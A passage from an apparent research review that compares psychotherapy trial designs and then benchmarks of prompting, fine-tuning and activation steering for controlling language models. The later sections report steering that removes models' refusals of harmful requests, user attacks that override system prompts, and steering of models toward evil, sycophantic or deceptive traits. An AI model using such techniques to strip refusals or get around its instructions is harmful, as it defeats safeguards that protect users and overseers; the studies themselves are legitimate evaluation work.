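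Wampold and colleagues answered that hundreds of comparisons will produce a few large differences by chance, so critics cannot disprove the verdict by selecting those differences afterwards. Supporters of the therapy that does worse in any single trial can also find a reason to discount the result. In one trial, 3% of couples who had insight-oriented marital therapy had divorced four years later, compared with 38% of those who had behavioural marital therapy. A leading behavioural therapist replied that the insight therapists had been free to use helpful non-specific methods that the behavioural manual left out.

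This answer works against exceptions that critics choose after seeing the results, but not against a difference that a theory predicts in advance and that recurs in new trials. Defenders of the verdict can still say that the less effective treatment was not bona fide, as they might say of relaxation for OCD. But then the verdict doesn't apply to the comparison between exposure and relaxation, so it gives a patient with OCD no reason to think the choice between them is unimportant.

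Wampold and colleagues conceded much of this in 1997. Most of the treatments in the trials they analysed were behavioural or cognitive, and they noted that depression responds to many treatments while OCD may not. They said it would be unwarranted to conclude that all therapies work equally well for all disorders.

### Ranking therapies through shared comparators

Analysing each disorder separately leaves few trials for each pair of therapies. Network meta-analysis addresses this by adding indirect comparisons. If CBT beats a waiting list by 0.8 in some trials, and psychodynamic therapy beats a waiting list by 0.6 in others, the indirect estimate is that CBT is better by 0.2. The method combines such estimates with any direct ones and can then rank all the treatments. An indirect estimate is less precise than either of the two comparisons it is based on, because their variances add.

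The method assumes that the trials are otherwise alike, which statisticians call transitivity. If the CBT trials had milder cases or used questionnaires that register larger improvements, those differences might account for the entire inferred 0.2. Smith and Glass's results show how this can happen. Their gap of 0.2 between separate sets of studies fell to 0.07 when the therapies were compared within the same studies.

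Networks also involve many comparisons. Twelve treatments make 66 pairs. Wampold and colleagues describe a simulation in which comparisons of twelve equally effective drugs produced at least one false difference 70% of the time.

Cuijpers and colleagues combined 331 trials of therapy for depression in a network meta-analysis. According to Malkomsen and colleagues, it found that every common type of therapy did better than usual care or a waiting list. It gives much firmer information about CBT than about other therapies, because 211 of the trials examined CBT and only 21 examined psychodynamic therapy. Only a third of all the trials had a low risk of bias.

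*Efficacy and acceptability of third-wave psychotherapies in the treatment of depression* (Schefft, Heinitz and colleagues, 2023) compared CBT with newer related therapies, such as mindfulness-based therapy. In 55 trials, none of the newer therapies was significantly better than CBT. Metacognitive therapy was estimated to be 0.59 better, but the interval ran from just below zero to 1.21, which is too wide to establish an advantage or to rule out a large one.

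Trials for generalised anxiety disorder showed a similar pattern. In *Psychotherapies for Generalized Anxiety Disorder in Adults*, Papola, Miguel and colleagues (2023) pooled 65 trials with 5,048 patients. To assess transitivity, they checked whether the patients' age, sex and initial severity, and the number of sessions, differed across comparisons, and found no serious imbalance. CBT beat usual care by 0.74 and relaxation beat usual care by 0.59, but no therapy differed significantly from another in effectiveness.

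At follow-up, only CBT was still significantly better than usual care, which is partly why Papola and colleagues recommend it as a first choice. This does not show that CBT was better than the other therapies at follow-up, because one therapy's effect can be statistically significant and another's narrowly miss significance even when the two effects are almost the same.

In *Which psychotherapy is most effective and acceptable in the treatment of adults*, Setkowski, Palantza and colleagues (2023) reviewed 43 trials for borderline personality disorder. They found some significant differences between therapies, but these were based on very few trials, and no treatment was clearly best. Transitivity is also harder to believe here, since the treatments ranged from 3 to 312 sessions.

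The clearest sign of a difference between therapies for a single disorder comes from a 2014 network meta-analysis on social anxiety by Mayo-Wilson and colleagues. Individual CBT outperformed psychodynamic therapy by 0.56 (interval 0.11 to 1.00), but only three studies of psychodynamic therapy contributed to that estimate. Wampold and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of psychological treatments together and found no more variation than chance would explain, but such a test can miss a single treatment that differs from the rest.

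### Small differences and equal ones

Malkomsen and colleagues cite a count of 86 trials comparing CBT with psychodynamic therapy for various disorders. There was no significant difference in 59 of them, while CBT did significantly better in 21 and psychodynamic therapy in 6. If the two were always equally effective and each trial made one fair test, we would expect about four significant results, split evenly. The results favoured CBT more often than chance would explain, but this may be because some trials used poor versions of psychodynamic therapy, not because CBT itself works better.

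To show that two therapies are nearly equal, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then rule it out. One trial with 341 depressed patients tested only whether psychodynamic therapy was worse than CBT by more than the chosen margin. It ruled this out for average depression scores, but could not rule it out for the proportion of patients who recovered.

The pooled trials make a large average difference between credible therapies unlikely. They do not rule out small differences, or larger ones in particular disorders. As with the two classes of antidepressant, even equal results would not show that two therapies work in the same way.

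## Trials of therapy against active controls and with parts removed

To find out how much of a therapy's benefit comes from its techniques, researchers either compare it with a control treatment that leaves them out, or remove one part and see whether patients do worse. The result depends heavily on what the comparison group receives.

### From waiting lists to supportive therapy

The weakest common control is a waiting list. Researchers measure patients on the list at the same times as everyone else but do not treat them until the trial ends. This accounts for natural recovery, but the waiting patients have no therapist, no explanation of their problem and little reason to expect to feel better yet, so therapy can do better for many reasons unrelated to its technique. In a large set of adult depression trials, therapy did better than waiting lists by about 0.70 standard deviations after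 corrections for outliers and unpublished results.

Patients in a usual-care group receive whatever care they would have had outside the trial, which might be antidepressants and regular visits to a family doctor, or almost nothing. Therapy's advantage over usual care in the same set of trials was 0.31, less than half its advantage over a waiting list, so how effective therapy appears depends on the comparison group.

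Supportive therapy is a stronger control. The therapist listens, sympathises and helps the patient to talk, but teaches no particular technique. In 2012 Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 31 studies of supportive therapy for depression. Supportive therapy did better than waiting lists and usual care by 0.58, and other therapies did better than it by only 0.20. They estimated from such differences that a third of patients' improvement would have happened without therapy, about half came from what supportive therapy provides, and 17% came from specific techniques.

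Like the invented example of neutral and targeted fine-tuning, this split assumes that the effects of the parts add together. The 17% is also uncertain, because the advantage of 0.20 disappeared when Cuijpers and colleagues adjusted for the researchers' allegiance.

A control can also be a weak version of a real therapy. In *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025) examined 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies, which rely on an empathic relationship and the patient's own experience, with other approaches. Many of these studies used the humanistic therapy as the control, and only about half of the humanistic treatments were bona fide. However, whether the humanistic treatment was bona fide made a significant difference to only one of five outcomes, so weak versions do not obviously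 explain the results.

### Whether waiting makes patients worse

A waiting list may be worse than no treatment. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa, Noma and colleagues, 2014) combined 49 trials of CBT for depression, with 2,730 participants, in a network meta-analysis. Patients counted as responding if their depression score fell by at least half. The odds of responding were 2.9 times higher for patients who got no treatment than for patients on a waiting list, with an interval from 1.3 to 5.7. If 20% of waiting-list patients responded, that ratio would mean that 42% of untreated patients did.

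A nocebo effect is the opposite of a placebo effect, in that people do worse because they expect to. *The Other Side of the Coin*, a review of nocebo effects in psychotherapy, gives two reasons why waiting for therapy might cause one. Patients may expect no improvement while they wait, and they may stop using their own ways of coping because proper treatment is on its way. For example, a depressed man who would have started running again might put it off until his therapy begins.

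If waiting does harm patients, trials with waiting lists exaggerate the benefit of therapy. *Some exploratory evidence that wait-list conditions may act as a nocebo*, a commentary on the analysis, gives intervals for the odds of responding to CBT: 3.9 to 10.1 times the odds on a waiting list, but 1.3 to 4.3 times the odds with no treatment. CBT had no clear advantage over psychological placebos, which resemble therapy but are meant to lack its active ingredients.

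The evidence that waiting lists cause harm is still weak. The difference between waiting and no treatment did not hold after an adjustment for publication bias. According to the Mental Elf, a site that appraises mental health research, only a quarter of the trials had a low risk of bias, and small trials gave systematically different results from large ones, especially when they compared CBT with a waiting list. Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues later built a larger network of 123 studies and 12,596 participants for *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials*. Patients on waiting lists again did worse than patients in every other control group, including the no-treatment group. The researchers recommended weak controls only for early trials of a therapy, and stronger ones for trials meant to confirm that it works.

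Networks like these rely largely on indirect comparisons. A more direct test is to vary only what people are told. In *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, researchers gave problem drinkers the same brief written materials. They told some that the materials were the treatment, and others that they were on a waiting list and would get the treatment in four weeks. After four weeks, the first group reported drinking less and the second reported drinking as much as before. But people who believe they were treated may feel they should report improvement, so the result does not prove that waiting kept anyone from drinking less.

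AI researchers largely escape this problem, because an unmodified copy of a model does not know that another copy received the training.

### Controls with the same structure

A control with a therapist and regular sessions may still be much weaker than the therapy. Suppose experienced therapists give patients 16 hours of individual CBT, while graduate students run an eight-hour discussion group and steer the conversation away from depression. If the CBT patients improve more, the cause may be the CBT techniques, but it may also be the extra hours, the more experienced therapists, the individual sessions or the chance to talk about their depression.

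A control is structurally equivalent to a therapy if it has the same number and length of sessions, the same individual or group format, and therapists with the same training, and if it leaves patients free to discuss their problem. Baskin and colleagues (2003), in *Establishing Specificity in Psychotherapy*, sorted trials with placebo-style controls by whether the controls met this standard. Therapy's advantage was about 0.47 when the control was structurally weaker and about 0.15 when it was equivalent. They concluded that therapies were not demonstrably better than well-designed placebos.

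The drop from 0.47 to 0.15 is large, but Baskin and colleagues compared different trials, much as Smith and Glass did when they first compared classes of therapy. Researchers who design careful controls may also study different disorders or use stricter measures. A more controlled test would randomly assign patients within a single trial to a therapy, a weak control or an equivalent control.

A structurally equivalent control can also be too similar to the treatment or too different from it. A therapist who is allowed to discuss a patient's fear of lifts will find it hard not to suggest trying one, and the control then contains some exposure. But therapists usually know when they are delivering the control, and may do it with less conviction. The control would then convince fewer patients, and so would lack a common factor as well as the technique.

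### A control that became a treatment

Trials for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) have used an unusually good control, present-centred therapy. Researchers devised it to test whether patients in trauma-focused CBT need to think or talk about the traumatic event, which many find hard. *A Pilot Study of Mindfulness-Based Exposure Therapy in OEF/OIF Combat Veterans* explains that it was meant to contain every element of effective PTSD treatment except the focus on trauma. Patients learn about the disorder, keep diaries of stressful situations and work on current problems with a therapist who knows PTSD well. They do not do exposure or restructure their beliefs.

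Patients did so well with this control that researchers began to study it as a treatment. In 2019, the medical review organisation Cochrane published *Present-centered therapy (PCT) for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in adults*, which covers 12 studies with 1,837 participants, many of them military veterans. In three studies, present-centred therapy reduced symptoms by 0.84 standard deviations more than a waiting list or minimal attention did (interval 0.59 to 1.10), a large effect for a therapy designed as a placebo.

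Trauma-focused therapy was still better than present-centred therapy at the end of treatment, by 6.83 points on a standard interview scale (interval 1.90 to 11.76). The reviewers had decided to call the two therapies similar only if the whole interval was below 10 points, so they did not count as similar.

The gap then shrank to 1.59 points at six months (−0.46 to 3.63) and 1.22 points at a year (−2.17 to 4.61). Both intervals lie well below the reviewers' margin of 10 points, so by that standard the therapies were similar by then. They were probably not identical, because when the reviewers used standardised differences, which let them include more trials, trauma-focused therapy did better by 0.32 at the end of treatment and by 0.17 at both later points, with intervals that excluded zero.

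Present-centred therapy also kept more of its patients, with a dropout rate about 14 percentage points lower than in trauma-focused therapy. *Present-centered Therapy Versus Trauma-focused Treatments for PTSD* (Belsher, 2019) notes that not every patient may want or benefit from trauma-focused treatment. Present-centred therapy could be the better choice for someone who would drop out of trauma-focused therapy early, even though it is slightly less effective.

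A rough split of the benefit would attribute 0.84 to the shared elements and 0.32, a little over a quarter of the total, to the focus on trauma. If waiting makes patients worse, that would inflate the 0.84, and the split probably understates the share due to the trauma focus. On the other hand, Cochrane warns that the trials were mainly designed to test trauma-focused therapy, which may have biased them against the control.

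It is also debatable whether the 0.84 is non-specific. Therapists use the technique of solving current problems as the main ingredient in some treatments for depression. The control is a good test of the trauma theory because it leaves out the ingredients that are important under that theory, but it still includes some that are specific under other theories of therapy.

### Taking cognitive therapy apart

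In a component study, both groups receive a real therapy, and the two versions differ in only one part. A dismantling study removes a part from an established therapy, while an additive study adds one that researchers hope will improve it. Therapists can deliver both versions with some confidence, which is harder with a placebo.

The best-known dismantling study is *A Component Analysis of Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment for Depression* by Jacobson and colleagues (1996). Cognitive therapy for depression has three parts. Patients first become more active, then learn to question their automatic negative thoughts, and finally work on the deep beliefs behind those thoughts, such as "I am unlovable". According to the theory behind the therapy, changing these beliefs matters most.

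Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to one of three treatments:

- behavioural activation alone
- behavioural activation and work on automatic thoughts
- the full therapy, including work on deep beliefs

The same four experienced cognitive therapists delivered the full therapy and both shorter versions, and they favoured the full one. If their preference affected the results, it should have helped the full therapy. But the full therapy did no better than either shorter version at the end of treatment or six months later, and it did no more to prevent relapse over two years.

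The shorter treatments also reduced negative thinking as much as the full therapy did. This fits the suggestion that the two therapies work through a shared cause, though recovery itself could also have reduced negative thinking.

With about 50 patients in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.57 or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the cognitive work. A later trial suggested that behavioural activation was better than cognitive therapy for severe depression, but Lorenzo-Luaces and Dobson (2019) note in *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy (CT)* that nobody had replicated that finding.

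The design has another limit, which *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* explains using this trial. Every patient received behavioural activation, so the comparison shows only what cognitive work adds to it. Suppose that either component alone would lift a patient's mood by 8 points, and both together by only 9. Cognitive work would then look nearly useless in this trial because it adds only 1 point, although alone it would work as well as behavioural activation. A factorial trial avoids this by randomising each component separately. Two components give four groups, which receive both, only one or the other, or neither, so researchers can measure each component's effect with and without the other.

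### Pooling the component studies

In *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, Ahn and Wampold (2001) pooled 27 comparisons from 20 articles published in the 1990s, including the Jacobson trial. On average, patients who received the additional component did slightly worse (d = −0.20), but the confidence interval (−0.54 to 0.15) included zero. The results varied no more than chance would predict. They concluded that the components did not produce the benefits of therapy, and that the occasional trial in which a component seemed to matter was a false positive.

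That conclusion was too strong for so little data. The interval included a small benefit, and Ahn and Wampold acknowledged that their test for variation could have low power with small studies. They also pooled dismantling studies with additive studies, and measures of the treated problem with all other measures.

Bell, Marcus and Goodlad separated these in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (2013), a review of 66 studies with 3,244 participants.

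| Type of study | Difference at end of treatment | Difference at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantling | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| Additive | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41) |

The figures are for the problem being treated, and a positive number favours the version with more components. Removing a component made almost no difference, while adding one helped a little. Neither change had a significant effect on other outcomes.

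The benefit in the additive studies does not seem to come from longer treatment. It was 0.14 both in the eight studies where the added component came with extra sessions and in the 26 where it did not. The benefit at follow-up is less certain. It fell to 0.24 when Bell and colleagues left out one extreme result, and in 2015 Flückiger, Del Re and Wampold could not reproduce the long-term benefit when they reanalysed the data with a method designed for repeated measurements.

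One possible reason that adding a part helps while removing one does no harm is that researchers choose different parts to add and to remove. They usually add a part because they think it will help, and often remove one because they suspect it is useless. Their expectations may also influence the results, as with other allegiance effects. The order of the parts could matter too, because patients tend to improve most early in therapy. That improvement may be attributed to the parts that come first, so a later part will seem unnecessary when it is missing.

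Equal results in a component study are also ambiguous in principle. Both groups in the Jacobson trial's main comparison received specific techniques, so their equal results show at most that one particular technique was unnecessary, not that common factors caused the improvement.

The most serious objection is that nearly all of these studies were far too small. Bell and colleagues reasoned that if a whole therapy beats a placebo by about 0.48, one part could plausibly contribute half of that, or 0.24. Detecting that would take over 250 patients in each group. The average study had 23 per group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.84, which is larger than most whole therapies achieve against a waiting list.

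Cuijpers and colleagues (2019) found the same weakness in component studies limited to adult depression. In 22 comparisons from 16 studies, the fuller treatment was better by 0.21, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.39. Only one study was large enough to detect a small effect, and in that study adding emotion regulation training improved CBT. None of the others could reliably detect a difference below 0.55, and only one of the 16 had a low risk of bias. Cuijpers and colleagues drew no conclusion about which ingredients matter.

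Pooling helps with the small samples, but the average doesn't show which components a therapist could leave out of treatment. The 16 studies tested 15 components, and only four of those appeared in more than one comparison. An average of 0.21 could mean that every component helps slightly, or that two help a great deal and the rest do nothing.

A newer method, component network meta-analysis, combines many trials to estimate how much each component of a therapy contributes. *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma* applied it to 18 components. Exposure reduced PTSD symptoms by 0.85, though the interval ran from 0.06 to 1.60, and no component had a significant effect on depression. This supports the view that a specific ingredient can improve the symptoms it was designed to treat. But the simplest form of the method assumes that the components' effects add up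 without interacting, which a factorial trial can test.

### The dispute over eye movements

Researchers have repeatedly tested the eye movements in eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), in which a patient recalls a traumatic memory while following the therapist's moving finger with her eyes. EMDR is an effective treatment for PTSD, but patients also recall the trauma in ordinary exposure therapy. Critics therefore compare the eye movements to a purple hat. If a therapist wore one while delivering exposure therapy, patients would recover and the therapist could wrongly credit the hat.

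The obvious way to test the eye movements in EMDR is to give some patients the same treatment without them. Bell and colleagues found ten such dismantling studies, with an average difference of −0.02 between the two versions. They noted that many of the studies seemed designed to debunk the eye movements, and small trials with that aim could miss a real benefit. Lee and Cuijpers (2013) analyzed a different selection of trials and found that eye movements improved the results of treatment by 0.41.

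Defenders of EMDR suggest that following a moving finger occupies working memory, so the traumatic image becomes less vivid while the patient holds it in mind. If they are right, the eye movements help, but other demanding tasks, such as counting backwards, should help too.

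## Benchmarks comparing prompting, fine-tuning and steering

A developer who wants a chatbot to flatter its users less will usually try a prompt first, because writing one takes almost no effort. Fine-tuning and steering are worth the extra effort only if they work better. Several groups have compared the three methods since 2025. Most measured how well each method gets a model to mention a topic or adopt a style, which is easier to score than good conduct.

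### Five hundred concepts and three ratings

Most later work builds on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), which compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open Google models with roughly 2 and 9 billion weights. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to unrelated requests. For example, if the concept is baseball and the user asks for a poem, the poem should involve baseball.

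The 500 concepts were a random sample of feature labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists the features sparse autoencoders found in the Gemma models. A language model wrote the short label for each feature. The researchers also supplied 72 training examples per concept, in which a stronger model responded to a request and included the concept in its answer.

For prompting, a language model turned the concept into an instruction, which went before the user's request. Fine-tuning used the training examples either to adjust all the weights or to train a LoRA. Some steering methods also used the examples. One took the difference between average activations, as CAA does, while the team's own method, ReFT-r1, found its vector by training. The sparse autoencoder method instead used the vector for the feature whose label matched the concept.

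An LLM judge then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how well it answered the request (I) and how fluent it was (F). The score for a reply is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent and relevant reply that mentions the concept only weakly has ratings of 1, 2 and 2, and scores 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. If the concept is missing altogether, the ordinary average is still 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0. A mediocre reply with three ratings of 1 scores 1, which is higher than the score of a reply that is perfect in two respects and fails in the third. This is sensible, because an unmodified model gets top marks for fluency and relevance, and a broken model that repeats "baseball" forever gets top marks for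 the concept.

Steering also needs a strength, α, so the researchers tried a range of values for each method and concept. They kept the value that scored best on half of the test requests and reported its score on the other half, so that a lucky choice would not inflate the result. Prompting had no such setting.

The table gives average scores from *AxBench* for interventions at layer 20, with prompting and fine-tuning for comparison.

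| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 0.714 | no score |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting came first and fine-tuning second overall, though on the larger model LoRA scored slightly below ReFT-r1 and only a little over half as high as prompting. A single reply can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so a sparse autoencoder average of 0.151 means that at least about 85% of replies got a zero on at least one rating. By the same reasoning, so did more than a quarter of the prompted replies from the smaller model.

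### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

If Neuronpedia's label for a feature is wrong, steering with that feature produces something other than the named concept, and the judge gives it a zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that this had made sparse autoencoders look worse than they are. They took their own labels from the topic tags on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. A good feature for baseball should be active in most posts tagged "baseball" and in few others. They scored every feature against every common tag this way, dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They then tested 20 strengths for each feature, again using some requests to choose the strength and others to score it.

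On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums now scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features, using their old Neuronpedia labels, scores were about as low as before, so the choice of features and labels seems to matter a good deal.

The title of Jørgensen and Hansen's paper says that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but the autoencoders still did worse than prompting, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge. LoRA was also a weak baseline on this model, scoring 0.602 against 1.075 for prompting. They did not train a LoRA on the Stack Exchange topics, but compared their scores with the old LoRA scores on the Neuronpedia concepts, so the comparison has the same weakness as Smith and Glass's first averages. Prompting did better on the Stack Exchange topics than on the Neuronpedia concepts, perhaps because the topics were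 simpler, and LoRA might have done so too.

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues had already chosen a separate steering strength for each concept, so better features are a likelier cause of the improvement than better tuning. The paper reporting the improvement mistakenly describes AxBench as using a single strength for all features, and presents tuning each feature separately as a change.

Jørgensen and Hansen also started from the autoencoder's features and kept only the topics for which a good one existed. A developer who needs to correct a particular fault, such as sycophancy, may find that the autoencoder has no feature for it.

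### Whether prompting is an unfair baseline

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the prompt baseline can seem unfair because developers trained these models to follow instructions. Developers did train them this way, but whether that matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer choosing a method already has a model that follows instructions, so for that choice, the prompt's reliance on this ability is no reason to discount its results.

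The objection is stronger when researchers want to know whether a sparse autoencoder has found the directions the model uses to represent a concept. A vector could represent baseball accurately and still steer less well than a sentence about baseball, so for this purpose a random vector is a better comparison than a prompt. Repeating the benchmark on the base version of Gemma, which was not trained to follow instructions, would show how much of prompting's lead depends on that training.

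In some other ways the comparisons have favoured steering. The prompts in AxBench used none of the 72 examples and were not tuned, while the strength of every steering vector was chosen for each concept. The wording of a prompt affects the results. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed template with prompts that a language model wrote for each concept. On Gemma-2-2B, the template raised the concept rating by 0.77 and lowered the relevance rating by 0.30, while the model-written prompts raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered the relevance rating by 0.11.

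A weak prompt can therefore make steering look better than it is. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, devised a way to remove accidental features of the training examples, such as their topic, from a steering vector. On three models, their vectors scored lower than prompting on AxBench but higher on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. They tuned the vectors separately for each concept, whereas the prompt was one short instruction to focus on the concept. Gemma-2-9B scored 71.9 on the truthfulness test with this prompt and 79.5 without it. No developer would keep a prompt like that, so this was hardly a fair test of prompting.

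Dependence on instructions can also be a weakness, because a user may be able to persuade the model to ignore a system prompt that tells it not to mention a subject. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, a better method for training steering vectors, which narrowed the gap with prompting on four sizes of Gemma. When the task was to keep a concept out of the model's replies, RePS withstood attacks in the user's prompt that defeated prompt-based defences.

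Long conversations may also weaken a prompt's effect. Xenos and colleagues followed 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B and counted the replies that were fluent and expressed the intended concept. The share fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt and from 93% to 80% with their steering vector. They tested only five concepts on one model, but most benchmarks stop after a single reply, so they would miss such a decline. They would also miss cases like the manager's, where the user tells the chatbot to take his side only in his second message.

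### Vectors that imitate a prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) studied what a prompt does inside a model and then built a steering method to copy it. They took a reply that a model had written under a prompt, such as one telling it to be sycophantic, and ran the same reply through the model without the prompt. Subtracting the activations without the prompt from those with it gives the prompt's effect on each token, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The effect was strong on some tokens and almost absent on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token.

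Their method varies the strength from token to token:

h' = h + α λ(h) v

The method calculates the number λ(h) from the activations h at that token, using a small formula learned in training. Where λ(h) is 0, steering does nothing. Training adjusts v and the formula for λ to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. Heyman and Vandeputte trained only on replies in which the prompt had worked and the text was coherent. They built versions that steer at one layer or at all layers, and also trained all-layer vectors with a constant strength.

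They first tested how strongly each method could make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. The table shows the average trait score out of 100, with the steering strength set so that steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones.

| Model | Prompt | All layers, varying strength | All layers, constant strength | One layer, difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 28.9 |
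| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 96.4 | 91.3 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 34.8 |

The varying version beat the prompt on all three models, but by a point or less on the two Llamas, and each trait had only 20 test questions. The 12-point lead on Qwen is more convincing. The simple kind of steering that most researchers use, shown in the last column, did far worse than everything else.

In a second test, models had to follow formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals. The best steering variant beat the prompt on two of four models and lost on the other two, by 14 points on Gemma-2-9B. Some instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector for "use sections" can't convey. Combining steering with prompting worked better than prompting alone. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, it raised accuracy from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence.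 A developer with access to the weights can use both methods, although researchers usually present them as rivals.

On AxBench, the varying all-layer version scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for the prompt. It included the concept more reliably, but on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

Steering did win these comparisons, but prompting supplied its training data. In the tests of character traits, the developer first writes prompts that work, then trains vectors to reproduce their effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering for sycophancy produced activations that were closer to the original prompt's, from layer 10 onward, than those produced by a paraphrase of that prompt. So when this kind of steering ties with prompting, the two probably work in much the same way, because Heyman and Vandeputte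 designed the steering to imitate prompting. The same inference would not be safe for a vector from a sparse autoencoder.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues later retested the all-layer method along with 22 others on the two Gemma models. Besides the three AxBench ratings, they measured general knowledge, mathematics, reading, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, and combined eleven measures of damage into one. On the smaller model, the all-layer method raised the concept rating by 1.31 points, compared with 1.08 for LoRA and 0.96 for the better prompt. But it also lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.30 for LoRA and 0.11 for the prompt.

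No steering method in the study had a stronger effect than the prompt without also doing more damage. This doesn't mean that prompting was best. Someone who needs the concept in every reply might accept less relevant answers, and the combined measure weights all eleven kinds of damage equally, which few developers would do. Some steering methods also did better than the prompt on particular abilities. But because turning up the strength usually increases both the effect and the damage, a researcher who reports only that steering beat a prompt on the target leaves out half of the comparison.

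Steering was also less dependable when requests were not in English. Yang, Jiang and colleagues built each intervention in English and tested the smaller model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The prompt kept all of its benefit, the all-layer method and LoRA kept about 92%, and the difference between averages kept 46%.

### Broad traits and exact words

Steering might do better if the target were a general tendency instead of a narrow topic. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, using targets for language style, personality and sentiment at three levels of detail. For example, the model might have to express personal autonomy at the first level, do so by describing choices as its own at the second, and use the word "self-authored" at the third. An LLM judge gave three ratings much like those in AxBench, but from 0 to 4, and the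 score was again their harmonic mean.

These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three subjects:

| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference in averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The four methods perform about equally well on broad aims. Steering does worse than the others when the manner of the output matters, and the simple vector fails almost completely when exact wording is required. Xu and colleagues think this partly explains the AxBench results, because labels for autoencoder features are often very detailed.

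On the other two models, RePS did about as well on broad aims as the prompt without examples. Adding three examples put the prompt clearly ahead, at 3.33 against 2.87 on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.08 against 2.79 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Even then, the prompt used far fewer examples than the steering vectors, which were trained on 70 for each concept. Testing only the prompt without examples would have shown about equal results on all three models.

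Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored slightly higher for personality traits (90.8 out of 100, against 87.9 for prompting) and for misaligned behaviour such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). Prompting scored much higher for imitations of public figures (89.1, against 51.4 for steering). They suggest that a steering vector can shift a model's disposition but can't supply facts, such as what Marie Curie discovered.

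The near-ties came with a large loss of quality. Across all trials, steered replies averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with roughly 80 and 88 for prompted ones. Bas and Novak steered at a single layer, with the simple kind of vector that did so badly in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, so better methods might reduce quality less.

An instruction to avoid sycophancy is closer to a broad aim than to an exact word, which gives some reason to expect steering to be more competitive in alignment than it was on AxBench. But alignment often needs detail too. For example, a medical chatbot should disagree with a patient about a dose while staying kind about the patient's fear. This is a requirement about manner, and steering had already begun to fall behind on requirements of that kind.

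### Safety benchmarks and side effects

A few benchmarks measure behaviour directly. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three small open models, using 18 datasets. They steered the models to make up fewer facts, show less social bias, or stop refusing harmful requests, then measured the effects on other behaviours, including sycophancy, moral judgement and political opinions.

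They scored success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. If a model is unbiased on 80% of questions and steering raises this to 85%, the score is a quarter (5 of a possible 20 percentage points). To measure side effects, they squared the change in score on each of the other tests, averaged the squares and took the square root. As in Wampold and colleagues' analysis, squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling out.

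Steering worked best at removing refusals, which makes a model less safe. The best methods for this closed more than half the gap on most models. Results for made-up facts were erratic, and steering against bias always closed less than 20% of the gap, partly because the models already did well. Reasoning barely changed in any condition. Scores fell most, by up to 76%, on social behaviour, the group of tests that includes sycophancy. Steering against made-up facts also moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right.

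Some of this damage is avoidable. Siu and colleagues normally discarded any setting whose off-target KL was above 0.1, and when they dropped this limit, side effects often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the intended kind also reduced side effects, except for bias, where the relevant prompts were too similar to ordinary ones.

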